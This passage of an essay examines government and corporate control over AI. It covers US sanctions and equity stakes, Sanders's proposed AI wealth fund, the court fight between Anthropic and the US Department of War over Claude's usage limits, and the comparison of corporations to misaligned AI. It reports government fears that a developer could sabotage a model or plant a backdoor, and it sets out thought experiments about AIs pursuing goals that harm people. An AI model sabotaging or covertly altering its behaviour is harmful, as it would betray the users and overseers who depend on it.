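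The US government did not need authority over the International Criminal Court to cut its officials off from American companies' services. The companies' fear of penalties was probably enough. The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, in August 2025. He told Le Monde that Amazon and Airbnb had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. He can't vote in American elections or easily persuade the companies to disobey American law.

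### Buying part of a company

In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) notes that $5.7 billion of this was grant money the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. The stake came with very little formal control. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on the board and would vote with the board on most matters. Eight months later the stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to Malay Mail (2026).

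The government's influence does not seem to depend much on how many shares it owns. Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before they agreed the deal. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* says the White House was instrumental in his return, though the government had no stake in Nvidia. Trump told CNBC on the day of Huang's return that he "would have loved" one but did not want to get sued.

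The figure of 41 companies comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes these deals. Its *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 22 of the 41 deals as only announced, 15 as closed and four as partly closed. Congress did not approve the programme, but the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would authorise the Pentagon to buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries until 2037.

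### The United States, the European Union and China

All three powers use every one of these instruments, but they rely on different ones.

| Instrument | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | No general federal AI law; some state laws | AI Act and Digital Markets Act | Security assessment and registration for many public chatbots |
| Purchasing | Defence contracts; conditions on the models agencies buy | A €180 million tender for European-controlled cloud services | Reported ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres |
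| Export controls | AI chips and chipmaking tools | Mostly national, such as Dutch licences for ASML's machines | Rare earths and other minerals |
| Access to data | CLOUD Act orders and surveillance law | Direct orders to providers in other member states since August 2026 | Legal duty to assist state intelligence work |
| Sanctions | Bans on services to named people and organisations | Blocking of Russian state broadcasters online | Sanctions on foreign firms, such as the US drone maker Skydio |
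| Part-ownership | Intel and others | Mostly national; some jointly owned supercomputers | State chip funds; 1% stakes with special rights in units of ByteDance and Alibaba |

The United States can affect people almost anywhere through sanctions and export controls, because so many of them use American companies' products and services. The EU has few companies as large, so it mostly regulates foreign ones. China requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". It also holds 1% stakes in companies, with special rights that give it more influence than a stake that small normally would. Its stake in ByteDance's main Chinese company, for example, came with one of the three board seats.

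China's government probably has the most complete control over computing within its borders, and it answers least to the people who live there. Chinese technology companies are accountable to the state, but the public has little power to hold the state accountable. People can't vote the government out in a competitive election, the Communist Party leads the courts, and the government's rules for chatbots limit what people can learn about its failings.

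In the United States, voters can remove a president and courts can overrule him. But he can impose sanctions by executive order, his officials can grant export licences case by case, and he has bought stakes in companies without asking Congress. Voters can punish him for these decisions only at an election that is also about many other issues. The EU's elected Parliament must approve the Commission and can dismiss it, and companies can appeal against its fines in court, though few voters could name the commissioner responsible for AI. Even the most democratic government is not accountable to foreigners like Guillou.

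Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general claim. The EU's fines and Australia's age limit made companies do things their users could not make them do. The premise is nearly right about China and about secret orders in any country, where a government with little accountability adds to the power that people are subject to. Many cases lie between these, and people who want governments to own AI companies think ordinary regulation has failed too.

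### Who wants the government to own AI companies

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own shares. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, and to new ones once they reached that level, according to Newsday's account of a bill summary. His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes the rest of the plan. A seven-member commission would manage the shares and use their voting rights to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI business, so that the public would own half of it.

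Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections, according to Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale*. But Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto it.

Trump would prefer the government to take smaller stakes in AI companies. In an interview with Time magazine on 28 September, he said he would not nationalise the leading AI developers, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He wants the money more than the oversight, and in the transcript published by Time (2026) he warned that regulation could put companies out of business.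 *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) quotes him calling the Justice Department and the FBI his guardrails. Prosecutors are a poor substitute for the missing safety rules because they can act only when someone has broken a law.

OpenAI's Sam Altman privately suggested a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his plan, according to Fortune (2026). In July the company reportedly offered 5%, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Altman said he wanted to give Americans a share in AI's profits. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby mentioned other possible motives, such as making friends with Trump or winning government contracts. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick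 thinks Trump is demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go much further than either politician. In October, his *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued that nobody should leave a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so on 2 November he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He calls this a question of sovereignty.

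Ackerman's legal route is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president give the government priority for goods and services that national security requires. He had described the Act's limits a year earlier in Forever Wars. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and in 1953 Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. His answer is for the government to wait until AI companies need rescuing, then dictate the terms. If the courts objected, he would have politicians threaten to add justices to the Supreme Court until it abandoned the steel ruling.

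This is the weakest part of Ackerman's plan, because that ruling also protects everyone else. A president who could ignore it could seize a newspaper or a hospital as easily as an AI company, and Ackerman can't choose the president. The moment his plan depends on may not come soon, either. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders set a similar condition for their proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). In November, investors were still buying new shares in Anthropic.

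### The argument for public ownership

These proposals have different details, but together they suggest an argument like this:

1. AI companies built their products from knowledge that the whole public created.
2. People who supply something so valuable should share in the wealth it produces.
3. AI will affect everyone so much that the public should have a direct say in how companies develop it.
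4. Taxes and regulation cannot secure that share or that say.
5. A public body that owned shares would use them in the public's interest.

Therefore the public should own a large part of the AI companies.

The claim that AI was built on shared knowledge is largely true, because developers trained their models on books, journalism, computer code and conversations that other people wrote. But Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) objects that "influence does not create ownership", since every new technology borrows from older ones. A novelist who learned from Dickens, for example, owes Dickens's heirs nothing. Copying millions of books is more than influence, but the companies owe the authors for that, not the Treasury. And if AI comes from the collective knowledge of humanity, as Sanders says, it is strange to pay the dividends only to Americans, who are about 4% of humanity.

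Even without that history, one could think that everyone should share the wealth from a very profitable technology because many of them may lose their jobs to it. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that paying out 5% a year would give every American more than $1,000. That arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. But the public would own only half of the shares, so to pay the fund that much in dividends, the companies would have to pay their other shareholders another $350 billion. Otherwise the fund would have to sell shares, and it would lose votes each time.

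The public doesn't need votes for any of this, since a fund with non-voting shares or a tax on profits could pay the same dividend. The case for votes has to rest on the claim that people deserve a direct say. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict that their products will devastate people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. That is a good reply to the executives, but it doesn't show that the public would get much of a say.

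How much control the commission got would depend on the votes attached to its shares. With exactly half of the votes, it could block any ordinary shareholder resolution but could not pass one without support from other shareholders. Under Anthropic's current rules, half of the ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the votes on three of its seven directors. Unless the law overrode such arrangements, the public would own half of the company but have little say in its decisions.

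The claim that taxes and regulation can't do the job is the hardest to defend. Supporters of ownership can point out that companies lobby against safety laws and that the president opposes such laws. But the same pressures could weaken the fund's commissioners, since the president would nominate them and senators, whom the companies also lobby, would confirm them. Preferring ownership therefore means believing that a shareholder's vote would withstand this pressure better than a regulator's order. It might in one respect, since a shareholder can object to a decision without proving that it broke a rule.

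A post at Reason (2026) argues that Sanders's plan would violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Sanders calls the plan a tax, which needs no compensation. If the courts ruled that it was a taking, the government would owe about $7 trillion, roughly its total spending in 2025.

### Innovation and political abuse

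Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks even small government stakes would damage the industry. He argues that companies discover what works by competing, and that if the government owns part of some of them, officials will have to decide which firms and technical ideas deserve support. Firms will then try to please politicians instead of customers. He would prefer broad-based taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

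The threshold in Sanders's bill could discourage investment in start-ups. A start-up would owe nothing until its AI sales reached $200 million, when it would owe half of its shares. An investor who expected a 10% stake to be worth $1 billion one day would expect $500 million under the bill, so she would pay much less for it now or look for a similar company abroad. The effect on companies that are already large is less clear. They would pay the tax only once, and their investors can't take back the money that built the existing data centres. But those investors might hesitate to put in more if they suspected that a second "one-time" tax would follow.

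Thierer's other main worry is political abuse. The government has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it a veto over some decisions, and it has used its position to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The workers there may approve, and Sanders presumably would too. But politicians with similar power over an AI company could press it to change its models' answers about them or suppress answers about an election.

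Some of Thierer's evidence counts against his own alternative, though. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who said that commissions regulating an industry come to confuse the public's interest with the companies' interest. Kahn was writing about regulated companies in general, and the airlines he later helped to deregulate were private. Thierer also describes how the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage, and the government doesn't own those broadcasters. Officials can evidently abuse their power without owning shares if they have enough discretion over something a company needs. The OECD reports Thierer cites are better evidence against ownership itself, because the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, found political interference and patronage in state-owned companies.

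David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, similarly objects that nationalisation would speed up the fusion of corporations and government already under way. Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'* quotes him as saying that he could see why the proposal appealed to people, since AI companies keep telling them that they will lose their jobs. But he fears that AI "won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality," and that a government in charge of it would have a tool for surveillance and censorship.

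The best version of this objection is that the patient using the hospital chatbot would lose some protection against being misled if the government owned half of the developer. At present, a government that wants a chatbot to mislead people needs the developer to cooperate, and a developer that wants to mislead people risks trouble with the government. A supporter of Sanders could reply that his seven commissioners would be independent of the president, and that Sacks's objection applies at least as well to Trump's stakes, which have no commission.

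### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of a company loses money when it restrains that company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest when it decided whether to limit a model's release. If the government held the 5% that OpenAI reportedly offered, and delaying a dangerous model cut the company's value by a tenth, the delay would cost the government about $4 billion. Under Sanders's plan, a similar fall across the industry would cost the fund $700 billion and reduce each American's yearly payment by about $100, which would give millions of voters a reason to oppose the delay.

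Sanders's own proposals show how the two roles conflict. In March he proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres until the industry adopted safeguards, and in June he proposed that the public should get part of its income from the industry's growth. Perticone, in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI*, asked him how the two bills would fit together and found him a bit stumped. A body with half of the votes could accept slower growth for the sake of safety, which a private owner might not, but a commission that also has to fund people's dividends would find that much harder.

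The main reply to this objection is that governments already profit from the companies they regulate. The US government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, and the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax credits, direct investments and export deals that already tie it to the industry's success. But a stake in one company gives the government a reason to favor that company over its competitors, which a tax on all companies does not. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, has asked who would get the contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. The objection is therefore stronger against Trump's stakes, which he negotiates company by company, than against Sanders's tax, which would treat all large AI companies alike.

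Governments can also keep the owner and the regulator apart. Norway owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, but in 2004 it separated its offshore safety regulator from the agency that manages its oil and gas. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress divided the two jobs between different agencies because critics no longer trusted one body to do both. Separating the jobs doesn't remove the government's financial interest, but an official whose only job is safety has less reason to consider it.

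### The Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent

Supporters of public ownership most naturally cite the American precedent of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that has supplied electricity in the South since the 1930s. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim, a professor of business administration, recalls that the government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, during the First World War. In 1921 the car manufacturer Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, and promised a city with a million jobs. Congress turned him down and later created the TVA. Kim sees Ford's ambitions as a precursor of those of today's technology executives, and thinks public control of the river's power laid the foundation for economic growth.

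The TVA shows that government ownership can work. It still serves about ten million people and covers its costs by selling electricity. It is also regulated, even though it is public. The federal nuclear regulator inspects its reactors, and Tennessee fined it $11.5 million after one of its ponds spilled coal ash over hundreds of acres in 2008.

The TVA is a weaker precedent for Sanders's bill. Congress refused to sell Ford something that the public already owned, whereas the bill would take half of something that other people own. The TVA also didn't take over the electricity industry. Franklin Roosevelt wanted it to be a "yardstick" for judging whether private companies charged too much. The closest equivalent in computing would be a public cloud provider that competed with Amazon and Microsoft, such as the one that *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024)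 proposes. It would give people an alternative to the large companies without making the government their partner, but it would do little to control what those companies did with their own models.

The TVA's history also gives Thierer some support. In 2020 Trump dismissed its chairman over a plan to give technology jobs to foreign workers, and the TVA dropped the plan. In 2025 he dismissed enough directors to leave the board without a quorum for months. The president would also nominate Sanders's seven commissioners, and unless the law protected them from dismissal, they would have to consider how he might react each time they voted.

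## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

A government can put heavy pressure on an AI company without owning shares in it. In February 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of Claude, its AI model. Anthropic refused, and the department banned Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Anthropic has since won one court case over the dispute and lost another. The dispute is a good test case for who should decide how people may use an AI when an elected government and a private company disagree.

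### From contract to ban

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a two-year contract from the department, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

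Military users had their own version of Claude, with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human deciding to. The department apparently saw no danger in these limits at first, since it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

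In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it kept them because AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not had in mind, and because Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without supervision.

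Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, but officials now doubted they could depend on Claude.

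On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If he didn't, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would let the department exclude its products. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that these were odd threats to make together, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

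The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designations, under two laws, on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the department's four-page case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

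### Why the two courts disagreed

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of title 41 refers instead to "any person", and its list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic challenged its designation under section 3252 in California and its designation under section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The table compares the two rulings, using the National Law Review's summary of the D.C. Circuit's.

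| Issue | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, it was not a hostile saboteur | Yes, it trained Claude to refuse some tasks |
| Did its motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Was the government punishing speech? | Yes | No, it was reacting to a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, the department had to act quickly |
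| Did the department have to try something milder? | Yes, and its records show no sign that it considered this | No, it could choose a clean break |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle or access it through a backdoor. By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. She also said that the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

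Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit wrote for the majority that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But he wrote that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Katsas counted that as manipulating the model.

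Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversion or deception, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law. Otherwise, she said, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms the government disliked. At the hearing in May she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

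The majority's reading is plausible on the wording alone, since Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "adversary" and presumably meant the change to matter. But the results are hard to accept. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a cloud provider would be a supply-chain risk if it said it would cut off a government that didn't pay its bills. The National Law Review adds that any developer able to update its software could count as one. A definition that covers nearly every software supplier does very little to help officials identify the dangerous ones, and it leaves them largely free to pick the ones they dislike.

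The laws' different wording explains how Anthropic could win under one and lose under the other, but not why the courts disagreed about retaliation. Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which look more like punishment than a military purchasing decision does. But Hegseth made both designations at the same time, after the same quarrel, so it would be strange if only one were retaliation.

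The timing can't settle which view is right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both criticised the department publicly and refused the contract. The D.C. Circuit's view fits Hegseth's ultimatum, in which he demanded a change to the contract, not silence, and it fits the fact that Anthropic had called for AI safety rules for years without suffering for it. Lin's view fits the memo, which lists Anthropic's behaviour in the press as a reason for treating it as a greater risk. The memo seems to me the better evidence because it records the department's own reasons, though officials could have been angry about both the refusal and the publicity.

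### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had announced no decision by late November, so the designation under section 4713 remains in force.

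Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear this one, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The National Law Review reports that Anthropic has a permanent injunction in California against the other designation.

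The department has not softened its position. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Michael told CNBC that the company's products were "definitely" supply-chain risks because it forbade their use for managing battles and developing weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His explanation is hard to reconcile with other accounts. According to RedState, Anthropic had permitted weapons development, and Lin found that only the two limits still divided the parties when the talks failed.

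### What each side controlled

Anthropic owned Claude and knew how to train new versions of it, but it had almost no control over the copies the military was running. Once the department had a copy, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what military users typed. The contract banned using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous killing, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the ban and might never have known if officers had broken it.

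Anthropic did control what it trained into each version of Claude before delivery. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that a government lawyer told a court Anthropic might "manipulate the software" to stop it working as the department expected. Like Ken Thompson's programmers, the department was running software that other people had made. The department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

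This fear is reasonable, but it applies to every AI company, and banning Anthropic only means trusting a different one. A developer that planned to sabotage the military would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet than to argue in public. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit gave some weight to the possibility that Anthropic could send updates. But the evidence in California was that Claude can't be updated like ordinary software, because Anthropic must train a new model and the department must approve it.

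The government had legal authority over its own purchases, and influence over companies that wanted to keep it as a customer. That influence mattered far more to Anthropic. The entire $200 million contract was worth about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its July to September 2026 rate, but the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 if the government could enforce all its measures. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it.

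Those worries can lead contractors to go further than a ban legally requires. The D.C. Circuit upheld only a ban on using Claude in work for the department. But a contractor whose accountants use software built on Claude may not know whether the ban covers that, and the National Law Review says that some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. The court's majority doubted that the designation had done serious damage, noting that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. That shows that Anthropic could survive the ban, but a start-up that earned most of its money from defence contractors might not.

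The department depended on Anthropic too, at least for a while. In his announcement, Hegseth required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting repeated by Freedom Bunker. In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software.

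### What the other suppliers did to Anthropic's leverage

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" and that those vendors had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Sam Altman then told OpenAI's staff that they might think one military operation was good and another bad, but that they "don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC report quoted by Techdirt.

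A threat to withhold a product gives a seller little leverage if the buyer can get something similar elsewhere. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, do without the best American models or try to compel the companies. OpenAI's deal may have included some limits. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, but even if he was wrong, the deal gave the department an alternative to Anthropic.

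Both sides' arguments are also weaker because the military has other suppliers. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's decisions, but a company has no veto when the military can use one of its many competitors instead. For the same reason, Anthropic's refusal would not have protected Americans from mass surveillance if another developer was willing to help. Refusing did keep Anthropic out of something it thought wrong, which may be reason enough to refuse.

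A group of employees at two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They don't seem to have changed their employers' positions, though employees can sometimes overturn a company's decision, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

### Should elected officials decide?

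Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". A military's actions affect people who have never bought anything from Anthropic. Voters and Congress can restrain a president, but the public has very little power over Anthropic's founders. An army that needs a supplier's permission to act is in the position Ukraine was in with Starlink.

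The government's most troubling evidence is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin observed that this was an offer to relax the limits, not a demand to approve operations. She was right, but an officer facing an attack that only an autonomous weapon could stop would still have to call the company and wait for an exception.

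Amodei accepted much of the government's argument. He said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports his view that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use rather than decisions in particular operations. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

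That offer shows how little the argument about elected officials justifies. The argument is a good reason for the department to stop using Claude if it can't accept the terms, but not for forbidding an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude in its civilian business, as Hegseth's announcement did. The officials in this dispute also did not represent the whole elected government. Congress had not voted to require "all lawful uses" in AI contracts, and Hegseth, who required it, is an appointee.

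### May a company refuse a lawful use?

Companies have refused governments before without anyone calling them a security risk. In 2016 Pfizer tightened its controls to stop American prisons using its drugs in executions, which were legal in many states. Those states had to find other drugs or methods, but they could still carry out executions. On this view, Anthropic was only declining to sell one kind of service, and the department could buy it from another company.

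Amodei also argues that surveillance law may not have caught up with what AI can do. American agencies have bought people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to go through such records by hand, they could follow only a limited number of people. An AI could go through all the records and combine them with others, so a practice most people could once ignore might affect everybody without any change in the law.

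The best reply is that Congress should change the law, and that a company's opinion about what the law should be has no legal force. But Congress is slow, and people need to be able to tell it what is going wrong. AI developers know things about their models that legislators don't. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's actions would discourage people in their field from discussing the dangers of AI openly. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. An engineer may well say nothing if she thinks warning the public about a model could cost her employer billions of dollars.

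### Swapping the parties

People who dislike the Trump administration will tend to side with Anthropic, and people who distrust technology companies will tend to side with the government. One way to check for this is to apply the same principles to a similar dispute between different parties.

Suppose the owner of an AI company has large investments in a hostile country, and forbids the US military to use his model to defend that country's neighbours. If suppliers may set whatever limits they like, he may set this one. If the military has other good suppliers, his refusal is annoying but not dangerous. If he has the only adequate model, people could die, and a law compelling him to supply it would look much more reasonable. So a company's right to refuse should probably weaken as the government's alternatives disappear. Anthropic can't object that its motives are better than his, because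 he would claim good motives too.

Katsas's refusal to consider motives therefore has some merit, since judges and generals can't easily tell principled companies from self-interested ones. But they can ask whether a company disclosed its restrictions, which is close to Henderson's distinction. A restriction hidden in a model would be dangerous even if the developer meant well, because the department can't plan around it as it can with one written into a contract.

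Suppose a president tells the department to have an AI build a file on everyone who has attended a protest, using records bought from data brokers, and the department's lawyers say this is legal. A supplier that has agreed to "all lawful uses" has no contractual grounds to object, and if the programme is secret, voters can't punish the president for it.

A promise to do only what is lawful has in the past meant doing what the government's lawyers and a secret court believed was lawful. For years the National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans from telephone companies, and a secret court approved the programme from 2006. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

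A company that refused to build the files on protesters might be the only outsider that knew about them, and its refusal could at least delay the programme. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, the president's officials could try to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it had trained its model to refuse such work, and the company's good motives would be no defence.

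## Whether corporations already resemble a powerful AI

People made the decisions on both sides of the dispute over Claude, and any of them could have changed their mind or resigned. Premise 4 is that having a powerful AI make such decisions instead would make little difference in kind. The main support for this premise is the claim that corporations are already powerful artificial agents with goals of their own. If that is right, people have lived with something like a powerful AI for centuries.

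### Two uses of the comparison

The writer Tim Maly compared corporations to a powerful AI in 2013, in Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. He had been reading about an AI whose designers give it a goal close but not identical to human welfare. Such an AI might behave well until it had enough power to pursue its goal in ways that hurt people. Maly thought the pursuit of profit was such a goal. He suggested that companies had long made money by inventing things people wanted, but had perhaps since become able to reshape the world for their own benefit. He admitted that he had put the idea together hastily.

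In a late 2017 talk, published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that would turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Stross argued that companies may exist to make different things, such as cars or beer, but all of them must also pursue revenue to survive. He added that a company's employees, including its chief executive, are as replaceable as the cells in a body.

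In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Ted Chiang (2017), another science fiction writer, began with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a clever machine would never stop to ask whether this was a good idea, then realised that companies behave the same way. Their leaders can reflect on what they are doing, but markets don't reward them for it. In his Common Dreams essay, Jeremy Lent called the corporation a force already devouring the earth and proposed granting charters only to companies that pursue social and environmental aims alongside profit.

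Some people conclude from this comparison that AI is nothing new and so needs no special fear, while others conclude that corporations are as dangerous as AI and that people should fear them more than they do. Lent draws the second conclusion. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* is closer to the first, calling corporations "sociopaths" that have nevertheless been a great force for good. Readers easily confuse the two conclusions. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summed up Stross's talk as "don't worry about AI", but Stross had said that companies are already hard to restrain by law, and that AIs would be harder still because they change faster than lawmakers can respond. He also doubted that human-like, self-directed AI was coming soon, a view that the AI incidents of 2026 have made harder to hold.

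Only the first conclusion supports the argument that AI creates no new problem of control. Anyone who says corporations are as dangerous as AI assumes that AI is dangerous.

Chiang thought that companies were the real danger and that superintelligent AI was not a real threat. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and future AIs would both pursue a goal while ignoring much of what people value. But he denied that this resemblance could show AI to be harmless, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars doesn't prove that such plants can't exist.

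Chiang was writing mostly about capitalism, not AI, as some of Alexander's readers protested. But he did dismiss fears about AI, mainly on the grounds that technology billionaires were imagining a machine that behaved as they did. Alexander pointed out that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed the theory before the billionaires took an interest. Even if the billionaires had invented it, that would not make it false. Chiang later gave a more relevant reason when he told Perrigo, a journalist at Time, that he doesn't expect a computer ever to make itself superintelligent. He may be right, but corporations aren't evidence either way.

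### Katja Grace's argument

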